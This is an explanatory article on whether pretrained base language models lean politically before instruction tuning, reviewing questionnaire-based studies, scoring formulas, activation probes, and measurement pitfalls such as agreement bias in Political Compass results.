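# Do pretrained base models lean left or right before instruction tuning?

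## What is a base model, and what does it mean to say that it leans left or right?

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text, and not yet tuned to follow instructions, hold a conversation or give the kinds of answers people prefer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models, which are base models that have been trained further. Researchers have tried to place both kinds on the political spectrum, mostly by giving them questionnaires written for people. Chat models usually score left of centre. The results for base models are weaker and harder to interpret, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a text predictor to have a political side.

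### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, and adjust its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they minimise

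$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula doesn't reward balance or helpfulness. If a text opens with "Medicare for All would", referring to a proposal for public health insurance covering every American, the best prediction of what comes next depends on who tends to write those words and how they tend to continue.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave this opening to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", repeated the sentence, and then criticized the Democrats, much like a partisan op-ed. The chat version defined Medicare for All as a proposed reform and described the policy neutrally.

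Post-training accounts for the difference. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on example conversations where an assistant answers a user's request well. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. If the raters prefer an even-handed summary of Medicare for All to the op-ed, the op-ed becomes rare. If they also prefer mildly progressive answers to mildly conservative ones, the model's answers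 shift in that direction too, whether or not anybody intended it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, because predicting text by real and fictional people requires some model of those people. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, questions about a chat model's politics are mostly questions about the Assistant, while a base model has no default character. Its continuation depends on what sort of document the prompt resembles. For example, a base model will act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt is laid out like a transcript of a helpful conversation.

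The stages are less distinct than the definitions suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, lists three stages before instruction tuning: pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Midtraining is still next-token prediction, but on more carefully filtered data. Chat models can also affect pretraining data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A political tendency in the Qwen2.5 base model could therefore have come partly from the post-training of those chat models.

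### Three uses of the word "base"

Papers on political bias use "base" for quite different things, and a reader who skims the tables can easily go wrong.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use "base model" for a model with pretraining only, such as the base version of Olmo 3. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the "base model", meaning only that Terry had not yet fine-tuned it to favour coastal or Southern sports teams. It is a chat model and, like other post-trained assistants, tends to preface its answers with a disclaimer that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, have a "base" condition in which the prompt assigns no political persona,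 but all eight of their models are instruction-tuned.

Measuring the effect of pretraining alone requires a model without post-training. Terry's "base" results and those of Debevc and colleagues come from chat models, so they don't isolate that effect.

### Why people want to know

The question comes from audits of chat models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 current models and found 96.3 per cent of models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play scenarios instead. Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the margin was not statistically significant. According to KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans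 Left* (2026), the *Washington Post* tested leading models on hot-button questions and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments.

None of these audits can identify the source of the tendency. It might come from left-leaning pretraining text, from left-leaning example answers and preference judgements that developers collect later, or from both. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both the pretraining and post-training data of the open models they examined. The remedy depends on the source. If the tendency comes from web text, changing the instructions to raters will do little to reduce it, unless post-training can override it.

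The obvious test is to compare a base model with its chat version. For a few model families, researchers can also compare the model at each stage of post-training, because the developers of Olmo and Apertus have released copies of some models after each stage, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes. These comparisons help only if "lean" has a definite meaning for the base model.

### What "lean" could mean

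A model leans left or right if its outputs tend to favour that side even when someone rewords the question or reorders the answers. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, take this requirement of consistency from political science, which treats an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas. A model that argues for both sides has no reliable position on a left-right scale, however strongly worded each argument is. Researchers can look for a base model's lean in at least three places, and a result in one does not establish what they would find in the others.

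**Answers to a neutral prompt.** Here the researcher presents political statements, asks for agreement or disagreement, and averages. Faulborn and colleagues give an explicit formula. For the statements associated with one side $d$ (left or right), let $A$, $D$ and $N$ be the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Then

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}, \qquad \text{Total bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

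The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60 per cent of left-wing statements and 40 per cent of right-wing statements, and disagrees with the rest. Its bias scores are 0.2 for left-wing statements and −0.2 for right-wing statements, and its total is −0.2, a mild left lean. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and 0 in total, because the subtraction cancels out indiscriminate agreement.

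To support a claim about lean in this sense, researchers need to test many wordings of each statement, including some that reverse its meaning, and count how many answers were usable. If the model picks from a list, they must also vary the order of the options. Ceron and colleagues, for example, ran six versions of every statement under 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

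Base models often fail to produce a well-formed answer. Sakhawat and colleagues got round this by taking the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This method always yields an answer, even if the model puts nearly all its probability on some other continuation. Many base models score near the centre on tests like this, which can reflect either moderate answers or noise.

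In a **free writing** test, the researcher supplies an opening and looks at which side the continuation takes. This is closer to what a base model is trained to do, and the results can differ from questionnaire results. Tam found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text on every political opening, and suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of forced choice, where the model must pick from fixed answers and cannot say that there are arguments on both sides. That is hard to reconcile with *PoliticsBench*, which found a left lean in role-play, but it is a good reason to treat free-writing and forced-choice results separately.

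A single continuation is very little evidence of a lean, because the same base model can write in either party's voice. The model that called Medicare for All a disaster also completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". To show a lean, researchers would need to use openings that don't suggest a side, cover many issues, sample many continuations from each opening, and check that the people or software labeling the continuations do so accurately. The lean would then be the overall imbalance across all the continuations.

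As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which may carry political information that the output does not show. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Given a random tweet from each party, the cross-validated probe at layer 18 of 32 would rank the Republican one as more Republican about 93.5 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no partisan content, so the gap somewhat overstates how much more the activations reveal than the model's answers. Tam also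 pushed the activations along this direction while the model was generating text. The prompt "Medicare for All would" led to praise when they were pushed one way and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" when they were pushed the other.

This is good evidence that the model represents party differences in a form that can affect its writing, but not yet that the model leans either way, since anyone who follows American politics can tell the parties' tweets apart. To claim an internal lean, we would need a reason to treat some point on the axis as neutral, and such a reason is hard to give. In *The Neutral Mask*, the chat model's scores centred on 0.169, on the Republican side, while its text was even-handed. Tam traced 68 per cent of that offset to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets themselves.

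For a base model, the researcher would also have to train the probe on that model's own activations. Tam instead reused the direction from the chat model, and warns against reading the base model's scores on it as partisan. Even a well-made probe could find something that never appears in the model's output. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that four of five base models changed their answers in response to a biasing cue only about 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their tuned counterparts, although their activations already held a weak trace of the bias.

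### The questionnaires

Most of the evidence is about answers to prompts, and much of it uses one online questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on the economy, society, religion, sex and the respondent's country. The respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

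The test is popular, free and presents its results in an easily read picture, but it is a poor scientific instrument. Faulborn and colleagues note that there is little documentation of how its makers developed the propositions, or how and with whom they tested them. Some items are loaded, and some have little to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). Feng, Park and colleagues used the test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), but they acknowledge criticism of its unclear scoring, vague statements and libertarian bias, and add that it centres on Western debates.

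The scoring weights are secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed them by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Because fewer propositions affect the economic score, a single economic answer counts for more than twice as much as a social one. The propositions have hardly changed since 2001, and the point (0, 0) may not match the average opinion of any public today. It is also somewhat unclear what the vertical axis measures. Across the models Sakhawat and colleagues tested, it correlated with cultural progressivism on other questionnaires (0.72) but had almost no correlation with attitudes towards authority (0.03).

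It is also hard to get a stable answer from a model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's four options. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten chat models they tested gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking how Mistral 7B "perceives" a proposition, rather than for its "perspective", moved the model from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Some of these shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

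Rewording the questions can noticeably change one model's score without changing how the models rank. Sakhawat and colleagues found that, across seven newer models, wording explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in economic scores, while the choice of model explained 97 per cent. Wording's share of the total variation shrinks when the models are far apart, so a small share is compatible with a noticeable effect on a single model. In Röttger and colleagues' test, too, both models given reworded questions stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout.

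Academic surveys are better documented. The World Values Survey has measured social and political attitudes for decades, and Faulborn and colleagues drew on its political items as an alternative to the Political Compass. The choice of questionnaire can change which way a model appears to lean. GPT-3.5 gave a right-leaning answer on the Political Compass, agreeing that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but a left-leaning answer on the same topic in the World Values Survey, agreeing that government should do more to provide for everyone.

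Opinion polls, such as those of the Pew Research Center, come with real people's answers, so a researcher can check which groups a model's answers resemble without deciding where the centre lies. Voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters to parties before an election, focus on concrete policies. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from such questionnaires in seven European countries, such as one on free childcare for at least three days a week. They sorted the statements into eight policy areas, so a model can be classed as left-wing on welfare and right-wing on crime.

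All of these instruments were designed for respondents who understand that they are being asked a question. Faulborn and colleagues concede that prompting may not be the best way to assess base models, which aren't trained to answer prompts. They had to discard many of the base models' answers to maintain quality.

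## What did the first political compass tests of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 find?

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, published by Feng and colleagues in July 2023, was the first broad attempt to place base models on the Political Compass. It tested 14 kinds of language model, from Google's BERT (2018) to GPT-4. Other researchers had already scored GPT-2's writing with an ideology classifier, or trained models on text by partisan communities to study those communities. Feng and colleagues wanted a method that would work on nearly any model, including older ones that can't write a reply.

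### Asking a model that only fills in blanks

BERT and its relatives RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT are encoder models. They read a whole passage at once and predict words that someone has hidden in it. In pretraining, developers hide a random set of positions $M$ and minimise

$$-\sum_{t \in M} \log P(x_t \mid \text{the words left visible}).$$

An encoder model uses the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 uses only the text before it. Nobody had tuned these models to follow instructions, so they count as base models.

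Feng and colleagues turned each of the compass's 62 propositions into a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Each prompt began with a request to respond to the statement, followed by the statement itself and the words "I ___ with this statement", with the model's mask symbol in the blank. They compared the model's ten most probable words for the blank with two lists, which contain four forms of each verb. The verbs are "agree", "support", "believe", "accept", "approve" and "endorse" in the agreement list, and "disagree", "oppose", "deny", "refuse", "reject" and "disapprove" in the disagreement list. The researchers wrote both lists after reading the model outputs for 100 examples.

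Let $P_+$ be the total probability of the agreeing words among the top ten, and $P_-$ that of the disagreeing words. The larger total decides between agreement and disagreement. To decide whether the answer is "strong", the researchers normalise the two totals and look at the difference, which most naturally means

$$d = \frac{P_+ - P_-}{P_+ + P_-}.$$

If $d$ is above 0.3, the answer becomes "strongly agree"; if it is below −0.3, "strongly disagree".

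Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model's top ten words for the proposition "The rich are too highly taxed" include "agree" (0.40), "disagree" (0.20), "agreed" (0.04) and "concur" (0.03), and the other six are words like "deal" and "start". "Concur" is on neither list, so it doesn't count. That gives $P_+ = 0.44$ and $P_- = 0.20$, so $d = 0.24/0.64 = 0.375$, which is scored as "strongly agree". Without the normalisation, which the paper mentions only in its appendix, the difference would be 0.24 and the answer would be "agree".

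Most of the 48 listed words have little effect because they don't fit the sentence grammatically, as in "I support with this statement". The method therefore mostly compares "agree" with "disagree", and it records strong agreement when "agree" is about 1.9 times as probable as "disagree". That ratio measures how confidently the model predicts the missing word. It is a doubtful measure of how strong an opinion is, because a person can be quite sure that they mildly agree with something.

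### Reading the answers of generative models

GPT-2 and the other generative models got an open prompt with an instruction to respond to the statement, ending in "Your response:". Each proposition was run with ten random seeds according to the paper, but an average of five times according to the notes to the released code. A stance detector then judged whether each answer implied agreement or disagreement, and gave a confidence score. The detector was a version of Facebook's BART model, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first implies the second. Finally, a script opened the Political Compass website in a browser and clicked through the quiz with the resulting answers.

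To check the detector, three graduate students labelled 110 answers by hand. They found a clear stance in 80, and the detector classified 97 per cent of those correctly. The other 30 had no clear stance, but the detector had no label for that and assigned them one anyway. Its average confidence was 0.76 on the unclear answers and 0.90 on the clear ones, so Feng and colleagues dropped every answer below 0.9. Because that cutoff equals the average for clear answers, it probably discards many of them too, and it may let some unclear ones through.

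The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence about base models because the check pools answers from different generative models. Instruction-tuned models write things like "I strongly agree with this statement", which are easy to classify. GPT-2, by contrast, responded to a proposition about mothers' duty to be homemakers with a remark about women entrepreneurs. A later team found a detector of this type inadequate on the team's own data and trained a replacement.

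### Where the models landed

The models occupied all four quadrants of the compass. BERT and its relatives generally scored as more socially conservative ("authoritarian" in the website's terms) than the GPT models. The average distance from zero was 2.97 points on the social axis (standard deviation 1.29) and 0.87 on the economic axis (standard deviation 0.84). Feng and colleagues suggest that social media users argue about social issues more than economic ones because economic arguments require more background knowledge.

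The researchers' main explanation for the gap between BERT and GPT is the training text. Early pretraining relied heavily on BookCorpus, a collection of books, while later developers used more web pages. If web text is more liberal than older books, newer models could have picked that up. The researchers add that human feedback may explain some of the difference in GPT-3 and later models.

The books explanation is not very convincing. BookCorpus consists largely of self-published fiction from the web, so it isn't a sample of old books. Most of RoBERTa's training text came from web pages and online news, including a recreation of GPT-2's training data, yet RoBERTa scored 2.97 on the social axis, well onto the conservative side. Different sizes of ALBERT, trained on the same kind of text, also scored noticeably differently, as did different sizes of BART. Feng and colleagues attribute this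 to better generalisation in larger models, but it could equally be measurement noise.

Some of the models tested were also not purely pretrained, despite the paper's title. Of the 26 model versions listed in the appendix, Alpaca, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are chat models. The four labelled "GPT-3" are text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists these separately from the base GPT-3 models, which are named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI had fine-tuned at least three of the four tested versions on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that its raters scored highly. The results therefore include no base version of GPT-3, and as many as seven of the 26 models had already gone through some post-training.

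The cleaner comparison is between the BERT family and the generative base models GPT-2, GPT-J and the first LLaMA, but it is still seriously flawed because the tests differed. The BERT-family models filled in a blank, while the generative models wrote text for a classifier to label. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from the difference in tests.

### Where someone who agrees with everything would land

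"I agree with" is much more common in English than "I disagree with", so an encoder model might give a higher probability to "agree" whatever the proposition. Suppose that "agree" is four times as probable as "disagree" for a politically neutral statement. Then $d$ is 0.6, which counts as strong agreement. The ratio would have to fall by more than half for the answer to become a plain "agree", and below 1 for it to become "disagree".

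This would matter less if the compass had equal numbers of propositions on each side, because the errors would cancel. On the economic axis they do: nine propositions express a left-wing view and nine a right-wing one. But of the 43 propositions that affect the social score, 31 are authoritarian and 12 libertarian, going by their wording. According to the scoring weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the social score by 0.47 points per proposition on average. Someone who strongly agrees with everything should then score about

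$$(31 - 12) \times \frac{0.47}{2} \approx 4.5.$$

Debevc and colleagues used their full set of weights to score the same extreme answer to every proposition and got (0.0, +4.36). They label that answer "strongly disagree", which appears to be a mistake, since disagreeing with mostly authoritarian propositions should lower the score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did their own coding of the propositions. Leaving out some they considered non-political, they counted 25 right-wing and 10 left-wing propositions on the social axis. They too conclude that a respondent who tends to agree will score further to the right.

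The same weights can be used to score random answers as a benchmark. These scores average to the centre, but any one attempt usually lands some distance from it.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees with everything | 0.0 | about +4.4 |
| Strongly disagrees with everything | 0.0 | about −4.4 |
| Typical distance from zero, random answers | about 1.6 | about 1.0 |
| Average distance from zero, the 2023 models | 0.87 | 2.97 |

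The 2023 models scored closer to the centre than random answers on the economic axis, and much further from it on the social axis. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing would produce this pattern, because it cancels out on the economic axis and accumulates on the social one. Firm social leanings and mild economic ones would also produce it, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models had such a habit.

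RoBERTa's 2.97 is similarly ambiguous. A respondent who strongly agreed with 40 of the 43 social propositions and strongly disagreed with the other three, all authoritarian, would score about 3.0. A moderate social conservative who read every proposition carefully could get the same score, while a perfectly consistent hardliner would score about 10. To tell the first two apart, we would need to know how often RoBERTa agreed with the libertarian propositions, but the paper gives only the total.

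The paper quotes text-davinci-002 agreeing with three propositions: that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments, that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, and that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit. These answers could mean that the model leans right or that it simply agrees with what it reads. They are limited evidence about base models because text-davinci-002 is a tuned model.

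Feng and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable by trying six more prompts and running the propositions through six paraphrasing tools. They found the opinions of the four models they examined "moderately stable", with text-davinci-002 the most consistent. But a paraphrase keeps the direction of a proposition, so a model that agreed with everything would pass this test perfectly. Researchers could catch such a model by also asking about the opposite of each proposition. The bias formula that Faulborn and colleagues later used also addresses this problem, because indiscriminate agreement cancels out in it.

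The prompts also varied somewhat. The appendix mentions "minor edits" to draw out the opinions of different models, and the notes to the code say that different models may work better with different prompts. Some of the differences between models could therefore come from differences in the prompts.

### Does partisan text move the score?

The paper's second experiment provides the best evidence that the method detects something political. Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of text. Three contained news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums, with roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts each. The researchers first used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful. If the compass scores reflect politics, training on partisan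 text should shift them in the direction that text leans.

The most striking shift was RoBERTa's after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, when its social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. The paper reports that RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 for Reddit text and 0.64 for news, and its economic score by an average of 0.61 for Reddit text and 0.90 for news. The 1.60 can't be a simple average of the sizes of the three Reddit shifts, because the 6.00 shift from left-leaning posts alone would make that average at least 2.00. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled. Training RoBERTa for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push it to the ends of the scale.

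The six-point drop is less decisive than it looks, because the starting and final scores are almost mirror images, and a model that switched from mostly "agree" to mostly "disagree" would produce the same change. Left-leaning Reddit users might teach a model that switch by quoting conservative claims to argue with them. But arguing is common all over Reddit, and right-leaning collections generally moved the scores to the right. A general increase in disagreement can't explain shifts in both directions.

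*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning generative models can change their compass scores significantly, but that politically rich text does not shift the scores differently from neutral text. Some of the small shifts that Feng and colleagues saw may therefore come from further training of any kind. This objection is weaker against a consistent difference between models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text, because both get extra training.

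The researchers also split their collections at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump was first inaugurated. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the centre, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had picked up growing polarisation. Among the exceptions, RoBERTa came out further left on economics after training on later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on earlier ones. The amount of training text may explain part of the difference, because the later Reddit collections were also larger. The left-leaning one had 237,525 posts from before the inauguration and 558,125 from after it.

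Feng and colleagues also compared four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa without using the compass, by fine-tuning them to detect hate speech and scoring them by the group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.84 and the version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.03. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version did better, scoring 86.86 to the left-leaning version's 85.13. These gaps are small, and the pattern isn't uniform. They conclude that right-leaning versions tend to do better on hate speech against men, but the right-leaning Reddit version had the lowest score of the four on that target, 83.69.

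Still, these results don't depend on the propositions or the lists of agreeing words. Together with the opposite shifts on the compass, they are reasonable evidence that partisan text has some political effect on a base model. They don't show where RoBERTa stood before the extra training, which is the claim that indiscriminate agreement is most likely to undermine.

### Caveats and retests

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond the faults of the compass itself, turning free text into answers involves some subjective choices and depends on thresholds set by experiment. They considered asking multiple-choice questions, but small models such as GPT-2 handle those badly. They also point out that two numbers can't describe a model that is liberal on one issue and conservative on another. They report similar findings with a different questionnaire, 8 Values, so the results are less likely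 to be peculiar to the compass. The models might still have a general preference for "agree", which could affect any questionnaire that asks for agreement with statements.

Few researchers seem to have used the blank-filling method. *PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) reviews ways of giving political questionnaires to language models, and it cites four studies that prompt the model directly but only Feng and colleagues for masking. Later compass studies have mostly tested generative models, most of them instruction-tuned. No published study appears to have retested BERT or RoBERTa with reversed propositions included, although both models are free to download and small enough to run on a laptop.

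## What happens when base and chat models take the same political tests?

The 2023 compass scores mix differences between models with differences between tests. To measure how post-training changes a political score, researchers have to give a base model and its chat version the same questions in the same format, and score the answers by the same rules. Studies that try this mostly find base models near the centre and chat models to the left of them. But base models answer so poorly that researchers have to retry, relabel or discard a large share of their answers, which can affect the score.

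### Eleven tests and five base models

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The tests have 401 questions in total and include the Political Compass Test, the 8 Values quiz, Pew's Political Typology Quiz and two quizzes that match people with American or British parties. Rozado picked most of them by their ranking in Google's search results. Using 11 tests reduces the influence of any one test's quirks, but not of faults common to online quizzes.

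Each model took every test ten times, and Rozado's script sent each question without the earlier questions and answers. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, or a paragraph from an imagined web page. To get an answer, the script put one of 18 introductions before the question and one of 28 closing lines, such as "I select the answer:", after the list of permitted answers, choosing both at random. GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to a permitted answer or marked it as invalid. After an invalid reply, the script tried again, up to ten times. If every attempt failed, it left the question blank, or picked a random answer in the three tests that don't accept blanks.

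On the Political Compass, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests. The exception was the Nolan Test, where most of them scored as centrists. The base models scored very close to the centre, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers.

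Agreeing with every statement is unlikely to explain the base models' central scores on the compass, because a model that strongly agreed with everything would score about +4.4 on the social axis. The models may still have had strong response biases that cancelled out. For example, a model might tend to pick the first option after one closing line and the last option after another, and the random choice of closing lines would bring its average back towards the middle.

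### How good were the base models' answers?

Rozado published several checks on the quality of the answers, and the base models did worse on all of them.

| | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid replies | 11% | 42% |
| Invalid replies in a rerun without the closing line | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5's label matches Rozado's | 93% | 56% |
| The same agreement, corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
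| Median variation between attempts | 6.7% | 18.3% |

The two kinds of model gave invalid replies for different reasons. GPT-4's replies were invalid 33 per cent of the time and Claude Instant's 31 per cent, mostly because the models refused to answer and said they had no political preferences. The base models' invalid replies were more often incoherent or off the subject. In the rerun, which also used less random sampling and allowed longer replies, the base models had trouble finishing the tests.

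Because the script retried failed questions, the final answer sheets look far more complete than these rates suggest. If each attempt failed independently 42 per cent of the time, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 6,000 questions. Real failures probably cluster on particular questions, which would make ten in a row more common. For the chat models, the script had to insert a random answer only 105 times in 96,240 questions. Rozado gives no such count for the base models.

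The labels are a bigger worry. To check GPT-3.5's work, Rozado labelled 119 chat replies and 110 base replies by hand. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two labellers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. For the base models $p_o$ was 0.56, and a kappa of 0.41 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about a quarter of the replies.

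To estimate roughly how this affects a score, we can assume that GPT-3.5 reads some share of the replies correctly and guesses the rest. The share it reads correctly then equals kappa, and any real lean shrinks to about 41 per cent of its size. A base model with the chat models' average economic score of −3.69 would therefore score about −1.5. On that axis, a single set of random answers typically lands about 1.6 points from zero, but an average of ten sets lands only about 0.5 away. So a lean as strong as the chat models' should still have been visible, while one half as strong could have been hard to tell from chance. This estimate treats Rozado's own labels as correct, although an incoherent reply may have no correct label.

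Rozado cited the low overall coefficient of variation between attempts (8 per cent) in reply to Röttger and colleagues' suggestion that such tests resemble a spinning arrow. But this coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it depends on where zero falls on the test's scale. A model that scores 50 out of 100, give or take 5, has a coefficient of 10 per cent. If the same scale ran from −50 to +50, the mean would be zero and the coefficient would be undefined. Random answers to a long quiz also produce similar scores every time, so steady scores don't show that a base model has steady views.

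Rozado calls the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". They are compatible with post-training creating the lean, but also with a lean from pretraining that shows only after tuning has taught the model to answer questions. Most of the 24 chat models also had no base counterpart in the study, so comparing the two averages partly means comparing different model families.

A further experiment showed that fine-tuning can create a lean. Rozado trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text, from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, left-wing books and generated answers, and another on about 32,000 right-leaning snippets. Both copies moved in the intended direction across the tests. This is good evidence that a developer could create a lean on purpose with a modest budget, but much weaker evidence about ordinary post-training, because nobody picks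 that data for its politics.

Rozado wrote that the analysis could not determine whether models' political preferences come from pretraining or fine-tuning. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rozado's study for the finding that base models are comparatively neutral, but adds that political preferences "crystallize during the fine-tuning stage".

### Four matched pairs and thirty prompts

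Faulborn and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, testing four base models (Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) and a chat version of each. The other three of their 11 models are Falcon 40B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For each of 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, GPT-4 wrote one variant that kept the meaning but changed the wording, and another that took the opposite political side. For instance, one original statement is that it's good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The opposite version is that it's crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and is accountable to the people. Someone who thinks a democratic leader is desirable but not crucial could reject both statements, so the second isn't an exact negation of the first. But including opposite versions still guards against the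 indiscriminate agreement that may have distorted the BERT scores.

The researchers tested each version of a statement with nine different openings and with no opening, for a total of 30 prompts per statement. Some openings ask for a response or an opinion, some ask whether the statement is true, and one asks for a rating from 1 to 5. With three replies to each prompt, each model produced 8,010 replies, for a total of 88,110 across the study.

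The kind of stance detector Feng and colleagues had used performed poorly on these replies, so the team labelled 1,320 of them by hand and trained the detector further. The new version can also label a reply as "neutral" or "unrelated". On replies it classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.93 out of 1. The team dropped replies below that confidence level, about a third of the data.

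All four base models scored around zero overall. In all three open model families, the chat versions were further left, and this held across the different openings. GPT-3.5 also leaned left, but GPT-4 was close to the centre, so chat models don't always lean strongly. No model was clearly on the right, and none was extreme.

The base models' scores varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, which the overall scores hide. The base Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt opened with "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but strongly right-wing when it opened with "Please respond to the provided statement". The chat version still leaned left with the second opening. A study that used only one of these openings would have reported a clear lean, left or right depending on the opening. The base model's average over ten openings is near zero, but nothing suggests that these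 ten are a fair sample of all the ways to ask. By the consistency standard that Faulborn and colleagues adopt, the base model has no demonstrated lean.

Other changes also affected the base models' scores. Mistral 7B looked most right-wing when the statement had no opening, while Falcon 7B looked more left-wing without one. Llama 2 13B's scores on the Political Compass and the World Values Survey differed significantly. When Llama 3.1 405B reworded the statements instead of GPT-4, the Falcon 7B base model's score on them changed by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to +1. The other three base models' scores changed by less than 0.08. The score of Falcon 7B's chat version also changed by 0.15, so this sensitivity isn't unique to base models.

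### What do the discarded answers do to the average?

Faulborn and colleagues say that a large portion of the base models' replies fell below the confidence cutoff or counted as unrelated, but they don't give a separate percentage for these models. The figure could easily be more than half. For example, if the seven chat models lost 20 per cent of their replies to the cutoff, the four base models must have lost about 56 per cent to bring the overall loss to a third.

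The bias score leaves out unrelated replies as well as those removed by the cutoff. The hand-labelled test set gives an idea of the combined effect. It had 264 replies, but the category counts published with the detector's accuracy add up to only 182, which is about what should remain after the cutoff. Of those, 42 were unrelated. That leaves 140 replies across all 11 models, or 53 per cent of the sample, that could count towards a score.

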